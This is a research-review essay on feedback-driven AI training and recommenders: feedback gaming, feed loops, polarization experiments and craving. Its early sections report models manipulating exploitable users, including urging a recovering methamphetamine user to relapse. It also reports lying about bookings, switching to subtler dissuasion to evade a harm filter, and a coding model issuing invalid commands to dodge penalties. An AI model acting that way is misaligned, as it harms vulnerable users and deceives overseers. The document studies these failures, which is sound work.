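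In one example, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small amount would get him through the week. A model trained with a group of users of whom 10 percent were exploitable told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but warned him against relapsing when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

In another run, the notes mentioned favorite colors instead of character. Exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to tell them apart by color. It learned this faster than it had from the word "gullible", perhaps because that word had made it more careful at first. When the two groups started out identical, the model had to judge from the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent with the rest.

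All these conversations had only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. Their results are therefore about fast influence, which a short horizon doesn't prevent.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but when helping with bookings, the chatbot replaced its lies with attempts to talk users out of the trip, which are harder to detect.

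### Which behaviors changed the person

Williams and colleagues call what their model learned "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they thought suited deeper and more lasting changes in what people value. Their model mostly exploited the way its users already gave feedback, but the behaviors in the simulations differ in how much they changed the user.

| Learned behavior | Why it raised the score | What changed in the simulated person |
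|---|---|---|
| Showing partisans articles from the opposing side | They clicked more on their own side later | Their tastes |
| Lying about a failed booking | They couldn't see the failure | A belief about the booking, but not what they wanted |
| Talking users out of a trip | They minded less that nothing was booked | Possibly their wish to travel |
| Leaving out the risks of an action | They acted, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings | Their judgment about whether to act |
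| Encouraging a temptation or agreeing about politics | They already wanted to hear it | Nothing that the training could reward |

Telling someone to take drugs is the most alarming behavior on the list, but it belongs in the last row because therapy talk and political questions lasted only one exchange, so a changed user had no later rating to give. The model could earn its reward by telling users what they already wanted to hear. A real person might come away with a stronger craving or a firmer opinion as a side effect.

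Advice on actions comes closest to the case of Bob and the conspiracy content. The model pushed an undecided person toward an action, and the person took it, enjoyed it and then gave the model approval. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that the person would enjoy the action, which they admit is unrealistic.

### How much simulated users can tell us

One objection is that the experiment was set up to succeed, since a prompt told the simulated users what to approve of and the model learned to give it to them. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also point to the 2 percent result, which means the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users.

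This is a good answer to the objection that most people aren't so easily exploited, but a weaker one to the objection that real feedback is sparse and noisy. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of its replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). If 2 percent of a million replies went to exploitable users and they gave hearts at the usual rate, training would have only about 20 positive examples from them. A company with billions of replies would have plenty, but they would still be a small share of all the replies with hearts, so training might not pick up the pattern.

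There is some evidence that real users give approval in the way the simulation assumed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe sign appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage such replies. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and some may sincerely want to hand over their decisions. Still, training on these ratings alone would probably push a chatbot toward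 such replies.

A model trained on simulated audiences can also learn to influence real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Real people who were shown pairs of sales pitches chose the trained model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time. Only 2.60 percent of that model's pitches misrepresented the product, up from 2.28 percent before training, so false claims can explain very little of its success.

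### The GPT-4o update

The clearest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, when, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

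OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the flattery each change caused.

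The company's checks failed in a way the simulations had suggested they might. Its offline tests generally looked good, and it had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had found in 2024 that even such tests often failed to flag their manipulative models.

OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The added weight on long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But because it makes training count effects over a longer period, it could also reward slower changes that leave people satisfied for the wrong reasons.

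The episode is strong evidence that training on users' approval can reward flattery in a real product. It is much weaker evidence that the update changed users, because it lasted only a few days and OpenAI's account doesn't compare what people wanted or believed before and after.

### Training on live users

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to earn more hearts from users. They built a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then gave its predictions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in training, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the higher weight by 28 percent. Hearts were rare to begin with, so the larger increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The lower weight also reduced helpfulness by 4 percent,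 and the higher weight reduced it by 16 percent.

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often. With the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes repeated it turn after turn. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The extra goodbyes exploited this existing habit and didn't require any change in users' tastes.

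*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a faster training cycle at the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In one A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

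Composer also learned to exploit Cursor's scoring rules in two ways that did not change users' preferences. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers fixed both problems by changing how they scored the model.

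Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs. Users' scrutiny offers less protection when they enjoy the cheat, as many of the first users of the GPT-4o update apparently did.

Recommenders trained for longer-term engagement have produced small gains, but averages have hidden some losses. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports experiments on Pinterest's home feed that rewarded recommendations leading to deeper activity later in the session. Rewarding downloads and screenshots increased the number of weekly users by 0.1 percent. In another test, the home feed's overall figures improved, but retention and engagement trended downward among people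 outside the core user base, and activity fell on other parts of the platform. The paper's explanation is that a single threshold for rewarding activity didn't suit users who behave differently. The feed may therefore have served some of them worse without changing what they liked.

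## How recommenders shift tastes and how large the shifts are

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the feed could gain from polarizing its users only after training found a three-phase plan. A recommender can also shift people's tastes without any plan, through its ordinary cycle of showing them something, recording how they respond and choosing what to show next.

### A loop that needs no plan

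Take a viewer who likes documentaries somewhat more than comedies, and a feed that has a lot of comedies.

1. The feed shows her a comedy.
2. She watches it and enjoys it.
3. She now likes comedy slightly more than before, perhaps because she knows the performers.
4. The system adds the viewing to her record and raises its estimate of how much she likes comedy.
5. Her next list contains more comedies and fewer documentaries, so she has fewer chances to show that she still likes documentaries.

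Then the cycle starts again.

The fourth step can go wrong even if her taste never changed. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the person moves on, but the feed may keep bringing up the illness. People finish videos because they enjoy them, are frightened by them, or want to check a claim, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. Meta combines these descriptions with its existing signals, so it is unclear what happens when someone asks for one thing and then lingers on another.

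Many recommenders are also built on the assumption that their recommendations don't change users' tastes. Matrix factorization, a classic method, uses a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a fixed rating for each pair. Most of the ratings are unknown, and the system estimates them. If its recommendations change a user's taste, it treats her new ratings as better information about a taste she has always had. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzed a different method with the same assumption. It found that under certain conditions the system still ends up with correct estimates of what people like, even though its recommendations have been changing what they like. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that a system has left its users' tastes unchanged. The paper also showed that systems can polarize tastes when they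 mostly recommend what already looks best and rarely try anything else.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two parts of the cycle. In an "echo chamber", repeated exposure strengthens an interest or a dislike, and in a "filter bubble", the system narrows what it shows. Trattner's reader is in a filter bubble without an echo chamber, because the feed has narrowed around an interest the reader has lost. Someone who comes to love a song from hearing it on every radio station is in an echo chamber, even though no recommender is involved.

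### When an interest runs away

To find out when repeated exposure pushes an interest to an extreme, Jiang and colleagues write $\mu_t(a)$ for a person's interest in item $a$ at step $t$. The number is large and positive if the person is keen and negative if they dislike the item. The distance between the person's interests now and at the start is $\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert$, the square root of the summed squared changes. The interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

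$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty,$$

and strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty.$$

Under weak degeneracy, the interests will at some point move beyond any given distance from where they started, but they may come back. Under strong degeneracy, they eventually move beyond any given distance and stay there.

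Both theorems concern a single item that the system shows endlessly. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy follows if there is some level of interest at or above which interest always has some chance of rising, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. This is easy to satisfy, since even an interest that goes up or down by a random amount each time, with no tendency in either direction, meets the condition. Weak degeneracy therefore tells us little about what will happen to a viewer within a year.

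Strong degeneracy requires two more conditions. The person's interest in the item must change by no more than a limited amount in one step. On average, it must also rise by more than some fixed amount per step once it is high enough, and fall by more than that amount once it is low enough. The person then ends up either loving or hating the item without limit.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a viewer who was shown five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item moved the viewer's interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They compared five ways of picking the items. One picked at random. Two were "oracles", one using the viewer's true current interests and the other using the true strength with which clicks on each item reinforced interest in it. The last two were standard learning methods that balance showing items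 that have drawn clicks against trying unfamiliar ones.

The viewer's interests drifted under all five methods, even random picking. Drift was slowest with random picking and fastest with the oracle, which had advance information about which interests would grow and also collected the most clicks in the long run. Under every method except random picking, the recommendations and the viewer's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

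When the researchers added some noise to the first oracle's estimates, the drift sped up, because the noise occasionally brought up an item whose appeal grew faster than that of the current favorites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random picking and both learning methods, but not under either oracle.

The simulation treats every item as independent, so coming to love one comedy does not change a user's interest in another. Jiang and colleagues also note that it is hard to check whether real interests follow rules like these, because those interests are hidden.

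### A worked example

Interests can spread from one item to similar ones in the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. It represents a person's taste as a list of numbers $p$, one for each attribute an item can have, and each item as a list $q$ of the same kind. The fit between them is the inner product $p \cdot q$, which you get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Engineers usually read the fit from ratings or viewing time. After the person consumes item $q_t$, their taste changes in two steps:

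$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}.$$

The first step moves the person's taste toward the item if they like it and away if they don't, in proportion to how strongly they feel. The step size $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. The second step rescales the taste to length one.

Suppose our viewer's taste is 0.6 for comedy and 0.8 for documentaries, the feed keeps showing her pure comedy, (1, 0), and the step size is 0.5. The fit starts at 0.6. The first step adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to her taste for comedy, giving (0.9, 0.8). That list has length 1.20, so rescaling gives (0.75, 0.66). The table shows three rounds, and its last column is the inner product of her current and original tastes.

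| Comedies shown | Taste for comedy, which is also the measured fit | Taste for documentaries | Match with her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The feed made the same choice every time, but the measured fit has risen by more than half, so to the company the recommender appears to be learning the user's taste. A video that mixed comedy and documentary in her own proportions, (0.6, 0.8), would have had a fit of 1.00 from the start and left her taste unchanged.

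For a repeated item, Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives the fit after any number of rounds:

$$(p_t \cdot q)^{-2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left[(p_0 \cdot q)^{-2} - 1\right].$$

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero, so the fit approaches 1 for anyone who liked the item even slightly at the start. If people become less impressionable over time, with a step size that shrinks like $1/t$, their tastes change more slowly but reach the same limit. To maximize ratings in the model, the system therefore only has to find something the person mildly likes and keep showing it.

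A person who starts at (−0.6, 0.8) and sees the same comedies moves away from them instead, as the fit falls from −0.60 to −0.75, −0.86 and then −0.93. Showing everybody the same program can therefore split an audience into fans and haters. Dean and Morgenstern took their update rule from earlier work by Hązła and colleagues, who found this kind of polarization in a model with no personalization.

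The first step leaves the viewer's interest in documentaries at 0.8. It falls only because the model then rescales the numbers to keep the total length fixed. This is reasonable for viewing time, since people can't spend the same hour on both comedies and documentaries. It is less clearly reasonable for liking, because people can learn to love comedy without liking documentaries any less.

The model also leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of highly similar recommendations, which pushes against the loop. A simple rule that Jiang and colleagues analyze can show the difference:

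$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b.$$

If $k$ is positive, the interest grows exponentially from almost any starting point. If $k$ lies between −2 and 0, the interest settles at $-b/k$. For example, with $k = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, an interest of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, then 2.5, and approaches 2. A viewer who tires of comedy in this way will never become obsessed with it, however often the feed shows it. Real people probably follow different rules for different things, and we can't learn from the models which rule applies to whom.

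### Exposure, choice and taste

A recommender can change what people see, what they pick, or what they like, and evidence from real users has to separate the three. If a menu goes from two comedies out of four to three out of four, someone who picks at random will watch comedies 75 percent of the time instead of 50, with no change in taste. To find out whether taste has changed, researchers would later offer this person and a comparison group the same options and see whether they still choose differently. Even then, some of the difference might come from knowledge, since people can't pick a show they have never heard of.

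Recommendations clearly change what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of daily viewing to data on two million US Netflix users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. It used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Predicted change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, the company's approach about ten years earlier | −4% |
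| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Netflix didn't make these switches, but the researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. Its predictions of how viewers would substitute one thing for another correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results.

They also asked why a person who gets a recommendation for a title is so much more likely to watch it than an average person who doesn't. About 51 percent of the gap exists because the system picks people who were already more likely to watch, and another 42 percent because a recommendation affects those people more than others. Only 7 percent comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, although even that triples an average person's chance of watching.

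The model lets a viewer's preferences depend on everything they have watched, but it doesn't separate tastes created by earlier viewing from tastes the viewer already had. The results therefore show how much the recommender changes what people watch on Netflix, but not whether it changes what they like. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, also declined to make precise claims about how much the recommendations are worth to users.

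Changed behavior can outlast an intervention without any change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's campaign to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, the platform promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to sleep to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

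Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some of these users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. On this account, the campaign supplied the missing data and the system kept recommending similar videos, so the users' feeds changed but their taste did not. As evidence, they cite a shift in the feeds toward related content afterward, and differences between users who had seen a lot of such content before and users who had not. But a week of celebrity videos may also have made some people fonder of celebrities. The platform could test the two explanations by deleting the campaign week from the records of half the users who saw the boosted videos, then checking whether those users still watched more celebrity content.

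Showing people a rating for an item can change how much they say they like it. Lankireddy and colleagues mention early work by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) on how the ratings that shopping sites show with recommended items affect people's preferences when they consume those items. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number that people see first pulls their own judgment toward it. Suppose a site predicts that a viewer will give a film 4.5 stars, and she gives it 4, although she would have given it 3 without the prediction. She may have enjoyed the film more, or she may only have reported more enjoyment, and neither means that she will want similar films next month. The site still records the 4, so the feedback loop between her ratings and its recommendations can start from a taste she never had.

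### Partisan videos on a copy of YouTube

Most experiments that measure people's attitudes as well as their clicks concern politics. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most carefully controlled ones, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube, using real videos and rearranged sets of real YouTube recommendations. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, for up to five videos. A slanted version of the site offered three suggestions from the same side as the last video and one from the other, while a balanced version offered two from each.

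The slanted version changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher than on the balanced version, and the share that conservatives chose was 12 points lower. Picking at random from the slanted menu would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the results can be explained without a change in anyone's taste. With slanted suggestions, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

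Viewers' policy opinions hardly changed. The researchers measured them a week before and immediately after viewing, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the effects of the slanted version were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Trust in the media and feelings toward the other party showed no consistent change.

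This null result is somewhat informative because the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They also detected an effect of the first video. Among moderates on the slanted version, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. The questionnaire could therefore detect persuasion, and the slant of the suggestions added little to it.

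A fourth experiment, with about 1,000 people, tested the effect of a rabbit hole, in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions, though almost 90 percent said they had learned something. The researchers also analyzed YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics and found that extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones.

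Liu and colleagues review other studies with similar results. In a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, nudges increased how much balanced news people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In another study, when automated accounts that copied real users' histories switched to moderate videos, YouTube's suggestions quickly moved away from extreme content. A feed's narrowing can therefore reverse when behavior changes, at least on YouTube at the time of that study.

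The website's main weakness is that its suggestions didn't adapt to each person's viewing history, so the study tested the effect of slanted suggestions but not the full feedback loop between suggestions and viewing.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a real feed changes what people think comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without the company's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed it.

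Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of gaining and losing the algorithm separately. Each figure in the table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (1,206 people) | Switching it off (3,759 people) |
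|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Combined index of political opinions | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |

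All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, which is small for one person but could matter across an electorate. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed.

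The group that lost the algorithm was three times as large as the group that gained it, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who turn the algorithm off keep following accounts they began to follow while it was on, and so keep seeing those accounts' posts. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and some of those who gained it began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

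On this explanation, the effect lasts partly because of what people continue to see. People who had the algorithm and then lost it still follow the accounts they followed while using it, so they see different posts from people who never had it. Their opinions might drift back if someone cleared the list of followed accounts. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

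The experiment found no effect in either direction on which party people identified with, on their well-being, or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party. This agrees with an earlier study by Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this was to be expected, because the algorithm had already shaped whom users followed before the experiment removed it.

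A more targeted change to the feed did affect hostility. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity toward the other party. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

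People rated their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. On the day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, and the uncertainty range for the 2.11-degree difference is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

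Emotions responded more strongly while people were scrolling. On a 100-point scale, anger was about 5 points lower with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher with more. But when the final survey asked how often people had felt such emotions while reading social media that week, the groups didn't differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the effect on emotions was probably short-lived. They didn't track the change in warmth beyond the next day.

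*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* shows the same gap between immediate and lasting reactions. It measured how X users felt about each political side after reading individual posts. Posts that the engagement-based algorithm picked left people feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. Guess and colleagues had instead asked about feelings in general, weeks or months into their experiment.

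A feed might also change public debate without changing anyone's opinions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modeled a chronological feed in which users could see only prominent accounts they had already retweeted. Users engaged less overall, but they spread their attention more evenly over those accounts, and the debate became less segregated. The whole effect came from how users divided their attention among existing connections, so a survey of individual attitudes would miss it.

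### What short experiments can miss

Dean and Morgenstern's model shows how a short experiment can miss a slow effect. If our viewer has a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.5 and sees five comedies a day, her taste for comedy rises from 0.600 to 0.602 after one day, a change too small for any survey to detect. It reaches 0.69 after seven weeks and 0.90 after 200 days.

But small effects may not add up. If each day's change fades overnight, as the anger in the X experiment may have done, 200 days will leave her about where she was after one. Liu and colleagues also reply that brief exposure often persuades people. They reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in one leading journal and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds and that many of the experiments had clear effects. Participants in their own study watched for 23 minutes on average. This is a good argument against the claim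 that YouTube's suggestions rapidly radicalize large numbers of people, but it is less informative about tastes that form over a year.

Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If a slanted feed moved 1 percent of people by half the length of Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and no one else, the average shift would be 0.005 of the scale's length, well below what their experiments could detect. They found no larger effects when they compared people by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, but they accept that they can't rule out a small susceptible group. They also say they were already close to the limit of how many people they could recruit for such a long task.

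Longer experiments are possible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge (2026)* assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to the platform's usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, in a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election. To measure tastes, researchers could end an experiment of that length by giving every participant the same menu, with the same followed accounts and no personal history, and recording their choices for several weeks. In the experiments on X, people either stayed on different feeds until the last survey or answered it only a day later.

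Such a test might also use a topic other than politics. Opinions about gun control are tied to party and hard to change, and Liu and colleagues expect that people may be more easily swayed on less prominent issues. Taste in music or comedy may be more flexible still. A feed could therefore greatly change what its users enjoy while barely affecting how they vote, and experiments about elections would detect only the effect on voting. These studies also provide little evidence about compulsive use, in which people may keep watching without liking the videos any more than before.

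Finally, comparing two groups on one platform misses any change that affects both. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that because ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. A comedian who notices that angry clips spread further will make more of them. Users with a chronological feed will also see those clips if they follow the comedian, so an experiment may find no difference between the groups even though the ranking has changed what both watch.

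## How repeated use can build wanting without liking

In the models of changing taste by Jiang and colleagues and by Dean and Morgenstern, people watch more of something because they have come to like it more. Use can also grow while enjoyment stays the same or falls. Someone may open an app forty times a day, get little pleasure from most visits, and still feel a stronger pull toward it than a year ago. Addiction researchers describe such cases by separating liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. Clicks and viewing time can rise with wanting even if liking does not.

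### How wanting and liking come apart

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for a theory of drug addiction they proposed in 1993. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Experiments on rats changed the two psychologists' minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an observer can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste.

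Some of these rats had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no sign of liking it more.

Robinson and Berridge call this dopamine-driven wanting "incentive salience." It attaches to rewards and to the cues that signal them, such as the sight of a syringe or the smell of a bar, and makes those cues hard to ignore. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains how Robinson and Berridge distinguish incentive salience from everyday wanting, which is a conscious desire for a stated goal. A smoker can consciously want to quit and still feel a strong urge to smoke when someone lights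 up nearby.

The theory adds that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of some people more reactive, a change called sensitization that can last for years after they stop. Because this system drives wanting rather than liking, drug cues trigger stronger urges while the pleasure stays the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

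Wanting may not require liking. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala in rats whenever they encountered a metal rod that gave them painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two encounters. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

The human evidence most relevant to everyday activities comes from Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Patients give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they have become apathetic about pursuing them. Some medications stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45 percent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can turn into compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or internet use. Other patients crave their medication and take far more than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

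### How far this carries over to media

Robinson and Berridge's theory originally covered only drugs, and a video doesn't act on dopamine receptors as a medication does. But they now think that sensitization can also develop without drugs in some vulnerable people. They cite brain scans that show unusually strong reactions to gambling cues in compulsive gamblers, to food cues in some binge eaters, and to sexual cues in people treated for compulsive pornography use. These scans don't establish that feeds or chatbots have the same effect. The studies also compared people who already had a problem with people who didn't, so the difference may have existed before the behavior began.

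The popular claim that an app is addictive because it "releases dopamine" is weaker still, since dopamine cells respond to learned cues for rewards in general, which could include a lunch bell. Sensitization would require the response to the same cue to grow with use, and the urge to grow with it.

Even drugs do not affect most people this way. Between 25 and 40 percent of those who try heroin become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* similarly notes that many people engage in potentially addictive activities without coming to harm. If a feed sensitizes anyone, it probably sensitizes only a minority of its users.

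### Habits and unpredictable rewards

People also repeat things out of habit, without craving them. In the oldest psychological sense, a habit is an automatic response to a situation, and it happens when a person's attention is elsewhere. Robinson and Berridge retell the story of a smoker who was telling a visitor that eating an apple is a splendid way to avoid a cigarette when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. He had lit the cigarette out of habit, because he had just finished an apple and always smoked after eating.

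Someone who opens an app every time they wait for an elevator may be acting out of habit. Many researchers test for habit by making the reward worthless and checking whether the behavior continues. Robinson and Berridge object that a strong craving could also make it continue. They think the way people respond to obstacles is a better clue, because people with addictions find money and a supplier with an ingenuity that no automatic routine could manage. By that reasoning, a person who stops using an app once its icon has moved to another screen had a habit, while a person who deletes the app at night and reinstalls it at breakfast is more likely to be driven by wanting.

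Unpredictable rewards can strengthen wanting directly. Rats are more attracted to a cue that food follows half the time than to one that food always follows. Unpredictable rewards also make rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later, much as earlier doses of a drug would.

A video feed is similarly unpredictable, since the next swipe may bring a wonderful video or a dull one. If a mixture of the two kept people swiping longer than a steady run of good videos, a recommender trained on viewing time could learn to supply the mixture. This is a conjecture, since the rat experiments varied whether food followed a signal and don't show how much of a person's scrolling is due to uncertainty and how much to the good videos.

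### When a craving looks like a preference

Robinson and Berridge describe a study of cocaine users that shows how misleading a choice can be. The users could press one button for an infusion of saline or another for a dose of cocaine so low that they felt nothing and their heart and circulation showed no detectable change. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer with only the record of presses would have concluded that they preferred the cocaine button.

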